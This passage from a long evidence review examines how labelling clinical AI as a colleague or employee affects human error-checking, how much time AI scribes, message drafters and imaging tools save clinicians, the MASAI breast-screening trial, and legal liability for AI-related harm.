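If every gap between confidence and accuracy came from overconfidence, the figures imply that physicians' average confidence was about 74% in the control group, 76% with reminders and 88% with equal responsibility. The reminders would then have improved calibration by making physicians more accurate, with almost no effect on their confidence. Equal responsibility would have made them more confident but less accurate, which is more dangerous for patients.

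The trial gives some support to the worry about sharing responsibility. It provides little evidence about calling AI a colleague, because the physicians shared responsibility with the AI's developers and nobody presented GPT-5.2 as a member of the team. Each statement also came with its own prompt during the cases, so the trial cannot separate the effect of splitting responsibility from the effect of the prompt.

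### Telling managers that the AI is an employee

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested the label's effect directly, though outside medicine. Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 13% worked in healthcare, but none reviewed clinical work for the study. Of the managers surveyed, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their employer listed AI agents (programs that can take actions towards a goal as well as write text) on a chart of staff or workflows.

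About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors, which were job descriptions for the human resources managers and budgets for the finance managers. Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, but the story about their origin differed:

- In the tool group, the manager had drafted them with an AI tool that she had recently started using.
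- In the AI employee group, "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to her, had drafted them. ALEX-3 had been on her team for six months and appeared on the organisation chart.
- In the human employee group, a recent hire called Alex had drafted them. He or she had also reported to the manager for six months.

Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that were real errors) with recall (the share of real errors that the manager flagged):

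F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A manager therefore loses points for missing errors and for flagging text that was correct.

Across all managers, the label "AI employee" made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The average F1 score with the label was only 0.004 lower than in the tool group. Effects did appear among managers whose employers already had AI agents on the organization chart. The table's right-hand column adds the label's estimated effect to the tool group's average.

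| Managers whose employers list AI agents | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 16%, and requests for further review rose by 44%. Wiles and colleagues describe the 16% as a fall in error detection, but the share of errors caught (recall) fell by 7 percentage points, or about 19%.

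Wiles uses the example of a spreadsheet to explain the shift in responsibility. A person who makes a mistake in one normally blames herself, she says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, but if she calls the spreadsheet Steve, she may start to think that Steve made the mistake. One manager interviewed for the study worked with an AI agent named Kevin. When something went wrong there, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake, Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*.

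Managers reviewed badly under the "AI employee" label, but more of them asked for the help they needed. Wiles describes the extra requests for review as passing the problem to someone else. When a further review was free, almost everyone asked for one. In the version behind the 44% figure, managers earned money for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost money for asking if they had caught most of them. The share who made the right choice rose by about 17 percentage points under the label. In a company with a good second reviewer, this would limit the damage but take up that reviewer's time.

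The result calls for caution. If 23% of the people who finished the experiment also had AI agents on the chart, the subgroup contained fewer than 200 managers, or about 60 in each of the three groups. These managers were more junior and more often worked for very large companies. Researchers who find no overall effect can usually find one if they split the sample in enough ways. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern, which makes their interpretation more credible, but they could not randomly assign managers to employers.

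The two groups' scenarios also differed in more than the label. In the tool group, the manager had made the drafts herself with unfamiliar software. In the AI employee group, someone else with six months' experience of similar work had made them. A sensible manager might check the new tool's drafts more closely whatever the AI was called. The experiment tests name, authorship and experience together, which is closer to what companies do when they put an AI agent on an organisation chart, but it cannot show the effect of the name alone.

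The label did not make managers treat the AI like a person either. Managers who thought a human called Alex had written the documents did not review them significantly worse than those who thought an AI tool had, even at companies with AI agents on the organizational chart. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an "AI employee" is a separate category. Managers held it partly responsible, as they might a person, but did not check its work the way they checked a person's.

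Their explanation for the subgroup result is that the label matters only to managers who find it believable, such as those who see an AI on a staff list every day. Managers who have never seen one there may ignore it. Managers at these companies may instead have learned from experience that an AI agent's work is usually good, or that somebody else also checks it. Either explanation would concern a hospital that gives its AI a formal place in the team, because the effect might appear only once staff are used to the arrangement.

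The figures in the tables come from a March 2026 draft that Wiles and colleagues marked as preliminary. According to HCAMag, they published a later version in July, subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", which again reports the 16% fall and limits it to managers whose employers list AI agents.

Others often omit that limit when they repeat the result. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (*MIT Technology Review*), states that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee", and gives the 44% as if it also applied to everyone. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) also gives the 18% without mentioning the subgroup. A public summary by the research team, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, lists damage to trust and professional identity among the experiment's findings. In the March draft, however, the evidence on trust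 comes from correlations in the survey, and the experiment found no effect on managers' worries about their jobs. Matthew Kropp drew a milder conclusion, telling *Fortune* (2026) that the team was not advising companies to keep AI off the org chart and arguing for defining its role clearly.

### What a teammate label does to trust and effort

Calling an AI a colleague might weaken checking by leading people to treat it as having a mind. *What's in a Name* (2026), a paper in *Human Factors*, examined such perceptions in three studies. In the clearest test, 505 US students imagined a new AI joining their team, described to half of them as a tool and to the other half as a teammate. Students who read "teammate" rated the AI as more able to plan and pursue goals (agency) and more capable of feelings.

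These beliefs went with slightly more trust and a greater willingness to work with the AI. Seeing more agency raised students' intention to interact with the AI by 0.13 points, but the label's other effects lowered it by 0.35. No one in the study was asked to find a mistake, so it offers only indirect evidence about oversight. A doctor who trusts "Alma" more might check its work less, while one who dislikes the idea of an AI teammate might check more or stop using the program.

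Companies call AI a "teammate" because they expect the word to improve cooperation. Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist at Purdue University, told Hoffa in *Teammate or tool* that research has not yet shown this benefit. People she talks to usually react badly to the idea because it makes them worry about their jobs and their value at work.

Calling an AI a teammate does not always change how people see it. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked about 150 people to imagine a working day with an AI described as either a tool or a teammate. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), both groups placed it well toward the tool end, at 28 for the tool group and 31 for the teammate group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

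Hoffmann and colleagues then compared people by how they saw the AI, regardless of which text they had read. Those who saw it more as a teammate felt much more team spirit. This is only a correlation, and the questions overlapped, since one scale asked whether the person and the AI formed a social unit and the other asked whether they had a good relationship. The earlier, failed comparison is more informative. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, most managers could say afterwards who had supposedly written the documents, so they had at least taken in what they were told. Hospital staff may not even notice a changed name on a screen. *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, a paper on people's motivation to contribute when they work with AI teammates, similarly concludes that simple human-like features are not enough on their own.

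Two experiments by Saeed Nosratabadi address effort directly. The subtitle of his paper, "The Teammate Trap", claims that human-like framing induces social loafing, or putting in less effort because others share the task. *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes both designs. In the first experiment, 400 people screened venture capital proposals with an AI labelled either an analytical tool or a teammate. In the second, another 400 moderated online content under one of the same two labels, with either high or low accountability for their work.

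According to the description, the second experiment replicated the effect found in the first. The description gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell whether the loss of effort was large enough to concern a hospital. The accountability comparison is the most relevant part for medicine, because clinicians already sign for their decisions. If high accountability removes the effect of the label, doctors might be less vulnerable to it than office managers. But the "fully responsible" statement failed in Liu and Wu's trial, which is a reason not to count on this.

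People can loaf when working with a machine even if it has no special label. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which people searched images for defects, either alone or in a team with a robot. Those working alone found about four in five defects, while those working with the robot found about three in five. Both groups spent about the same time searching and looked at about as much of each image. Both also strongly agreed that they had made an effort and felt responsible. People's sense of responsibility may therefore be a poor measure of how well they check, because their attention can fade while they still feel responsible.

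Results differ for other tasks. Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, watched 28 people brainstorm in groups of four with help from a chatbot. Some left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. The study was small, and producing ideas is very different from finding someone else's mistakes.

| Study | Participants | What differed between groups | What it measured |
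|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wu | 96 physicians | Stated responsibility, with matching prompts | Correct diagnoses |
| Wiles and colleagues | 813 managers | Label, with a story about who drafted the work | Errors caught |
| *What’s in a Name* | 505 students in the clearest test | Label | Trust and willingness to use |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | About 150 adults | Description of the AI's role | Team spirit and trust |
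| Nosratabadi | Two groups of 400 | Label, and accountability in one experiment | Effort |
| Defect search in The Psychologist | People searching images | Working alone or with a robot | Errors caught |

Only the experiment by Wiles and colleagues both varied what the AI was called and counted the errors that people missed. It included no clinicians, and the only trial here with clinicians did not vary what the AI was called.

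### How much a weaker check could cost

In the earlier example, the AI makes 10 errors in 100 cases and the clinician corrects 60% of them, so 4 remain. If an "AI colleague" label reduced the share she corrects by 16%, she would correct about 50%, and about 5 errors would remain. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes that a result from managers reading budgets and job descriptions holds for a clinician, and it treats the fall in the F1 score as a fall in errors caught.

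The extra requests for review change the result. Suppose clinicians also asked for second reviews as often as the managers did, and a second reviewer corrected half of the remaining errors in the cases she saw.

| Per 100 cases | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 10 | 10 |
| Errors left after the clinician's check | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Cases sent for a second review | 50 | 72 |
| Errors left after the second review | 3.0 | 3.2 |

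With a second reviewer available, the label would add 22 reviews and reduce accuracy very little. When no second reviewer is free, such as at four in the morning, the additional error would reach a patient. The table is based on the assumption that clinicians send cases for review without knowing which ones still contain an error. If they were good at recognizing when they were unsure, the second review would remove more errors under both labels.

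### How a partner design can increase scrutiny

There is little evidence that calling AI a tool instead of a colleague keeps people alert. GPT-4o's planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan without anyone having to call it a teammate. People rarely argue with a calculator, but they expect a colleague to explain herself and notice when she contradicts them, so a doctor who thinks of the AI as a fallible colleague might question it more.

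The evidence is better for building such questioning into the workflow. In Liu and Wu's study, the group that received reminders at the moment of disagreement had the highest accuracy. In the Everett trial, the synthesis gave doctors specific disagreements to check. Both designs compare two opinions, as a collaborator does, and leave the decision with the doctor.

Disagreement prompts don't help when the doctor and the AI make the same error. A hospital could catch some of these errors by also prompting doctors on a few cases where they and the AI agree. Liu and Wu add that clinicians might ignore the reminders over time, as Penda feared they would if they got too many alerts.

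A hospital can do all of this without giving the AI a human name. A system called "Chest Pain Decision Support" can have the doctor answer first, show her where the AI disagrees and remind her that the decision is hers. A plain name is the safer choice because the benefits of the word "colleague" are unproven and there is some evidence that it can do harm. Wiles's own advice to companies, that a named person should own every AI agent and answer for its mistakes, is also easy to follow under a plain name. Whether a title such as "Dr. AI" changes whom outsiders blame after an error is a separate question that belongs with the evidence on jurors and the public.

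None of these experiments gave clinicians the same AI under two names and counted the mistakes they missed. A trial could keep the workflow and the stated responsibility fixed, plant known errors in the AI's output and randomly assign the name. It would need about 400 cases with an AI error under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of errors corrected, and more if each doctor reviewed several cases. If the effect depends on the AI having an established place in the team, as Wiles and colleagues suspect, a trial lasting one afternoon could miss it, so the researchers would have to test the same doctors again after some months of working with "Alma".

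## What each design does to clinicians' workload

Checking Alma's work carefully takes a doctor time, and hospitals often buy such software to save time. The net time saved depends on how long the task took before, how often the software makes mistakes, and how much of the work the design leaves to the doctor.

### The time balance for one task

Let *m* be the minutes a clinician needs for a task without AI. With a supervised tool, she spends *r* minutes reviewing each output. A share *p* of the outputs need correcting, and each correction takes her *c* minutes. Her average saving per task is

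saving = *m* − (*r* + *p*·*c*)

The more carefully a clinician reviews an AI's drafts, the less time the AI saves her. Suppose a referral letter takes her 10 minutes to write, 30% of the AI's drafts need correcting, and each correction takes 5 minutes. Corrections then add an average of 1.5 minutes per letter. If she reviews each draft for 3 minutes, she saves 5.5 minutes per letter. If she reviews it for 8 minutes, she saves half a minute, and beyond 8.5 minutes she would be quicker writing the letter herself.

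They compete even more than this example suggests, because the formula assumes that she finds every draft that needs correcting. If her 3-minute review catches only half of them, she spends less time on corrections and her saving rises to 6.25 minutes, but 15 of every 100 letters go out with a mistake. A hospital that measured only minutes would judge the hasty review to be better.

A more accurate AI does not remove the conflict. If only 5% of drafts needed correcting, the 8-minute review would still save only 1.75 minutes, up from half a minute. Most of the review time goes on reading, and a careful reader has to read every draft, so the only large saving left comes from reading less.

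In a collaborator design where the doctor answers first, she still spends *m* minutes on her own assessment, so comparing it with the AI's opinion is extra work. If the comparison takes a minute, and she disagrees with the AI in 30% of cases and takes another 5 minutes to resolve each disagreement, the design adds 2.5 minutes per case on average. The second opinion may be worth that time, but the design can't save time unless the AI also takes over some other part of the work. In the Everett trial, answering first took about a minute longer per case than reading the AI's answer first, though the difference may be due to chance.

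### Visit notes

AI scribes are a good test of the balance between work saved and work added, because they take over a task that many doctors dislike and the electronic record logs how long each note takes. The most striking figures come from hospitals' own reports. According to Stanford HAI, doctors in several hospital systems said they spent up to 83% less time writing notes. That figure is the best of several results, and doctors who write less may still spend much time reading and correcting notes.

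Randomised trials have found smaller savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX scribe, the Nabla scribe, or their usual way of working. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that doctors with Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while the comparison group cut theirs by 18 seconds. The 23-second difference would save a doctor who sees 20 patients a day less than eight minutes daily. The trial lasted two months at one academic centre, and UCLA Health cautions in *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* that the results may not apply elsewhere.

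A trial at UW Health in Wisconsin, which ran from August 2024 to March 2025, found a much larger effect. *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, UW Health's own announcement, reports that each clinician saved 30 minutes of documentation a day. The two trials used different measures at different hospitals, so we can't tell from them whether the Wisconsin clinicians had better software, used it for more of their visits or had more paperwork to begin with.

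Studies without random assignment can overstate the time a digital scribe saves if they have no comparison group. The rapid review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes 12 dermatologists whose documentation time fell by about 20 minutes a day, and 19 keen users of DAX who saved 1.8 minutes per visit. It also describes a group of 3,442 doctors in which scribe users went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, while doctors in the same setting who did not use the scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period. Most of the scribe users' improvement would probably have happened without the scribe.

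| Study | Comparison | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Random assignment | About 23 seconds per note with Nabla |
| UW Health | Random assignment | 30 minutes a day |
| 3,442 doctors in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* | Users and non-users, before and after | About 12 seconds per visit |
| 12 dermatologists in the same review | Before and after only | About 20 minutes a day |

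The largest recent study followed doctors at five US hospitals for more than two years. Mass General Brigham, which helped to lead it, reports that scribe use was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day (10%). Total time in the electronic record fell by only 13 minutes (3%), so doctors probably spent some of the time saved on notes doing other work in the record. The doctors were not randomly assigned, but the result falls between those of the two trials and seems a reasonable guess for a typical hospital.

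### From writing to reviewing

Xiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers' emotional wellbeing*, reviewed 35 studies, 30 of them on AI scribes. Clinicians typed less, had less to remember and could pay more attention to the patient. But they now had to read drafts, correct mistakes, check for omissions, restore their own style, and decide which visits were unsuitable for the scribe.

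In the formula, the scribe replaces most of *m* with *r* and *p*·*c*. A simulation of primary care visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, found that documentation took 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But visits with the scribe were not significantly shorter when the time doctors spent reviewing and editing the note was counted.

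Doctors' comments vary in the same way. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one doctor reported saving 15 minutes a day, and another called the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". A third found it valuable for taking notes but said it could not produce a final version fit for closing the visit and billing. They may all be right, because a doctor who used to write brief notes has a small *m* to begin with, and one who is particular about wording will correct more drafts.

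Checking a scribe's note is also harder than checking a letter against a chart, because the doctor has to compare the note with the conversation. Replaying the recording would take as long as the visit did, so in practice she relies on her memory. She will probably notice that the scribe left out the pain at rest if she reviews the note right after the visit, but she may miss it if she reviews the note in a batch of 20 at nine in the evening, even though the review takes just as long.

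Two of the five randomised trials that Xiao and colleagues include are from 2026. One compared two commercial scribes in outpatient clinics, and the other compared DAX with a scribe called Abridge in an emergency department. Xiao and colleagues give the direction of the results rather than the minutes saved, and they class both trials as mainly favourable to clinicians' wellbeing. But they also list the outpatient trial among studies in which doctors felt better while measures from the record system changed little or inconsistently. They cite the emergency department trial as an example of doctors' continuing need to watch for omissions and misheard or invented content.

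### Scribes and burnout

An AI scribe could make a doctor's day easier without shortening it much. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, both products significantly lowered doctors' scores on a questionnaire about the mental demands of their work, according to the meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. Work exhaustion fell too. In the Wisconsin trial, according to Consultant360's summary, clinicians reported less exhaustion and less detachment from other people, but no significant gain in professional fulfilment.

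The biggest reported fall in burnout comes from weaker evidence. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems. Among those in outpatient clinics, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no control group, so its results can't separate the effect of the scribe from the effects of having a new tool or seeing a hospital act on paperwork.

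Xiao and colleagues found that the burden of documentation eased fairly consistently across the 35 studies, but results for burnout were mixed. Burnout also depends on staffing, patient numbers and how much control doctors have over their work, and a scribe that reduces documentation may leave these unchanged. The meta-analysis pooled studies of burnout and calculated a range in which the result at a new hospital would probably fall, and that range included no benefit.

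The research is also skewed towards favourable findings for reasons unrelated to the software. Of the 35 studies, 31 took place in the United States, and Xiao and colleagues judged the methods of only four to raise few concerns. Many volunteers were early enthusiasts. In several studies, the scribe's maker provided the software or training, or employed some of the authors. The randomised trials still support the finding that scribes relieve workload, but a hospital should expect less relief than the early pilots reported.

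### Draft replies to patients

It is harder to save doctors time with software that drafts replies to patients than with AI scribes, because the replies are short and the doctor has to read the patient's message either way.

Suppose a doctor takes 3 minutes to reply to a message, one to read it and check the chart and two to write the answer. A draft can save time only on the writing. If she needs 45 seconds to read each draft, and half the drafts need 90 seconds of editing, her average time per reply falls to 2.5 minutes. If the drafts are longer and take 75 seconds to read, she saves no time.

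A hospital that timed only the writing would overestimate the time saved. In the first version of the example, writing time falls from 120 seconds to an average of 45, a drop of more than 60%. But reading time rises from 60 seconds to 105, so the total falls by only about 17%. An evaluation of message drafters therefore has to time reading and writing together, and count the drafts that doctors throw away.

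Some doctors might still prefer editing a draft to writing a reply, even if it takes as long. But editing carries the same danger as reading a diagnosis before seeing the patient. Suppose the man with chest pain had written in before he came to hospital and mentioned in his third paragraph that the tightness now came on while he was sitting still. If the draft offers friendly advice about muscle strain, a doctor with 40 messages to answer may read the draft more closely than that paragraph.

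### Flags on lung scans

AI that reads images is often expected to let each radiologist get through more scans. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) examined this in routine practice. They studied 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung) that 389 radiologists in one US hospital system read between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites introduced the AI at different times from 2019 to 2022.

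The program examines each scan as it joins the queue. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top and shows the radiologist an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. The radiologist reads every scan and makes the diagnosis, so the program is a supervised tool.

After the AI came into use, the average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at a little over three and a half hours, and the patients' death rate was roughly unchanged. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the AI improved the workflow without making the decisions worse.

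The doubling is weak evidence that AI made radiologists more productive, because demand was already growing fast. Monthly scans rose from about 300 to 900 between 2013 and 2020, mostly before the software arrived. The often-quoted 16% increase in total volume compares 54,150 scans over more than seven years with 62,915 over about five years or less, so the monthly increase was much larger, probably around two-thirds. Radiologists would have had to read more of these scans with or without AI, unless the hospitals had hired more people.

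Ten scans a month is also a tiny part of a radiologist's work. If the hospitals changed who read which scans, the figure could double while the working day stayed the same. The fall in the number of radiologists from 309 to 187 could have the same effect, although a longer period includes more people who join and leave.

The time from order to diagnosis doesn't measure effort either, because it includes the wait for the scanner and the time in the queue. The average was more than three hours, so halving or doubling the time a radiologist spent looking at each scan would have changed it little. The alerts also did little to speed up urgent cases, because for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts appeared after she had opened the scan.

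### Learning or complacency

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly level. The drop could mean that they had learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or it could be automation bias.

Learning explains some of the findings better. Radiologists continued to diagnose a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans that the AI had passed as clear. If they had stopped looking for themselves, that figure should have dropped. They also did not reject a significantly smaller share of the AI's flags on night shifts, when tiredness might make them less critical (15.4%, compared with 18.5% on day shifts).

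Other findings that look more worrying have innocent explanations. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the AI's flags. But a radiologist who reads the median number of these scans sees only about seven flags a year. If she rejected flags at the average rate of 12%, she would still have about a 40% chance of rejecting none in a given year.

The same rate of rejection can come from very different amounts of checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's highlighted image. Those who did this a moderate amount accepted 91% of flags, while those who did it rarely and those who did it most often both accepted about 81%. The radiologists who rarely did it may have ignored the AI and trusted their own reading, and those who did it most often may have studied the AI's evidence and found faults.

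Follow-up scans don't reliably show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Clots can form or dissolve between scans, so a clear second scan doesn't show that the first diagnosis was a mistake. Even when the radiologist and the AI had agreed on a clot the first time, they agreed on one again in only 36% of second scans. Among patients who had a second scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the AI's flag, both found no clot in 65% of cases and both found one in 31%. These percentages fit a group of only about 26 patients, who presumably had a second scan because something still seemed wrong.

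The main problem is that the data show only whether radiologists agreed with the AI, and nobody independently established which scans contained a clot. Doctors also sent a different mix of patients for scans, with the emergency department's share rising from 56% to 75%. Different radiologists worked in different years, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that fear of blame for a missed clot could push radiologists towards accepting flags. Any of these three factors could lower the rejection rate even if radiologists' judgement and effort stayed the same.

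An expert panel could distinguish learning from complacency by rereading a sample of flagged scans from the first year and a later year, without seeing the AI's answer. Radiologists who had learned would accept more of the correct flags and still reject most of the false ones, while those who had become complacent would accept more of both. The difference matters for patients because a false diagnosis of a clot can mean months of blood thinners and a risk of bleeding. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate the AI's effect on diagnostic skill.

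### Removing a reading in breast screening

In the designs described so far, the AI produces something for a clinician to check. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening instead used AI to remove checks that people were already doing. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, which catches more cancers but takes a lot of specialist time, even though very few of the women screened have cancer.

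Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. The AI gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.
3. The radiologist sees the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, she reads the images first without and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas.
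4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, their instructions are to recall unless the AI is obviously wrong.

The comparison group had two radiologists for every mammogram and no AI. In total, 105,934 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
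| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first two rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The others give the trial's final results, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026).

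Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, and screening did not get worse on the trial's main measure, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers found between screenings, and they are often more dangerous. The trial had to show that AI would not increase them by more than 20%, and it narrowly did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) lists reduced interval cancer rates among the findings, but the trial did not establish a reduction.

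The AI group's higher sensitivity came almost entirely from extra cancers found at screening. That group had 76 more screen-detected cancers and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of these extra cancers might never have caused harm, which screening specialists call overdiagnosis. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, which is encouraging, and later screening rounds should show whether finding them early prevents advanced disease.

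Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they assumed that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. At that rate, the 48,444 readings avoided in the full trial come to about 970 hours, or six months of one radiologist's work. This is only about a minute per woman, but the total is large because so many women attend. The estimate leaves out any change in how long each reading takes, and a radiologist may slow down when she knows that nobody will read the mammogram after her.

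*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists reductions in reading from about 38% in one UK region to 63% in a Danish simulation, and argues that the size of the reduction depends on where a programme sets the threshold for a second reader. A programme that sent only the top 2% of mammograms to two readers would save more time, but a single radiologist would be the only human check on more of the cancers.

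In the MASAI design, nobody reviews the AI's decision that one reader is enough, but a radiologist still reads every mammogram as a safeguard. In the trial's interim results, screening found six cancers among the 30,464 mammograms with scores from 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000 readings. People lose concentration in this kind of work. By contrast, screening found 136 cancers among the 490 mammograms with the highest scores, more than half of the AI group's total.

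Lång and colleagues intended the AI's scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to be less inclined to recall healthy women when the score was low, and to look harder when it was high. The rate of false alarms did not change, which suggests that this influence did no obvious harm, but they warn that radiologists may rely on the AI too much as they get used to it. All 16 radiologists worked at a single centre. Most were experienced, so a programme with less experienced radiologists would have less reason to expect the same result.

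The same technology can also add work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, radiologists met to discuss the case, even if neither reader had found anything suspicious. This comes close to a collaborator design and may catch cancers that both radiologists missed, but it saves no readings and adds cases to discuss.

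### Mental effort and who gets the time

Clinical AI can save time without reducing effort, and the time saved does not always go to the person who checks the AI's output.

| Design | Time | Mental effort | Who benefits from the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe drafts, clinician reviews | Seconds per note to half an hour a day | Lower, with continued vigilance | Mostly the clinician |
| AI takes the history, physician reviews | About 40% less physician time with g-AMIE, using actors | Reviewers found it demanding | Unknown |
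| Clinician answers first, then compares | Usually extra | Higher when opinions differ | The patient, through a second opinion |
| AI flags lung scans | No faster from order to diagnosis | Not measured | Probably the schedule |
| AI decides between one reader and two | 44% fewer readings | Fewer readings, more of them alone | The screening programme |
| AI as a third reader | Extra discussions | More disagreements to settle | The patient, if it finds more cancers |

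Outside documentation, the evidence on mental effort is limited. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates it as very uncertain for imaging and for decision support. Single studies found that AI added to the workload when it marked suspicious areas on images or sent alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians have to stop and decide whether each mark or alert is right, and many are false.

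Lower effort is not always a good sign. In Liu and Wu's trial, even the least accurate group of physicians reported a lower mental load. A clinician may find the work easier because the software has removed a tedious task or because she has stopped checking, and a questionnaire about mental load can't distinguish between the two.

Clinicians who use AI scribes seem to keep most of the time they save, at least for now. In the study of five US hospitals, they spent an average of 13 fewer minutes a day in the electronic record, about an hour a week, and saw half a patient more per week. If a visit takes 20 minutes, the extra appointments took about 10 minutes of that hour. The study didn't establish whether clinicians spent the rest with patients, on other work or at home.

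Hospitals have reasons to take more of the time that AI saves clinicians. They pay for the software, and Stanford HAI reports that one hospital system claimed a 112% return on its investment. Using the time for more appointments would benefit patients who are waiting to be seen. In breast screening, where many countries are short of radiologists, reading fewer mammograms could free specialists to see women who need further tests.

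But if a hospital fills the saved time in advance, it limits how carefully clinicians can check the AI's work. Take a doctor who writes 20 referral letters a week with the AI from the first example. With 3-minute reviews she saves 110 minutes, and the hospital might add five 20-minute appointments to her week. If she then decides that the letters need 8-minute reviews, she saves only 10 minutes, 90 fewer than the appointments need. She can stay late or go back to 3-minute reviews. A hospital could avoid this by measuring how long a thorough review takes before it changes the schedule, and by booking that time as part of her work.

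## Who is legally responsible when AI contributes to harm

If the doctor goes back to 3-minute reviews and one of her letters harms a patient, she is the one who signed it. But the hospital filled her schedule, and a developer built the software that made the mistake. Courts decide who has to pay under rules much older than clinical AI, and the system's design affects how those rules apply.

### Negligence, defective products and hospitals

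Most lawsuits against doctors are for negligence, which means harming someone through carelessness. The patient has to prove four things:

1. The doctor owed him a duty of care, as she does to anyone she treats.
2. She fell below the standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the same situation.
3. Her failure caused his injury.
4. The injury was a foreseeable kind of harm.

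A wrong diagnosis is not negligent in itself, because reasonable doctors sometimes make mistakes. Courts rely on expert witnesses and professional guidelines to decide what a reasonable doctor would have done. In England, a doctor usually meets the standard of care if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did and could defend it logically. The standard changes with medical practice, so if most emergency doctors come to use AI for chest pain, a doctor who refuses may have to explain why.

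Proving that a mistake caused an injury can be harder than proving the mistake. The patient normally has to show that good care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. He meets this test if prompt treatment prevents a heart attack in 70% of patients like him. At 40%, his claim would normally fail in England, although some US states would compensate him for the lost chance.

Under strict product liability, a patient has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that the maker was careless. This doesn't make AI developers liable for every error. European law treats a product as defective when it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and US courts often ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design or given a better warning. A program that misses 2 heart attacks in 1,000 patients might not be defective under either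 test, particularly if doctors miss more.

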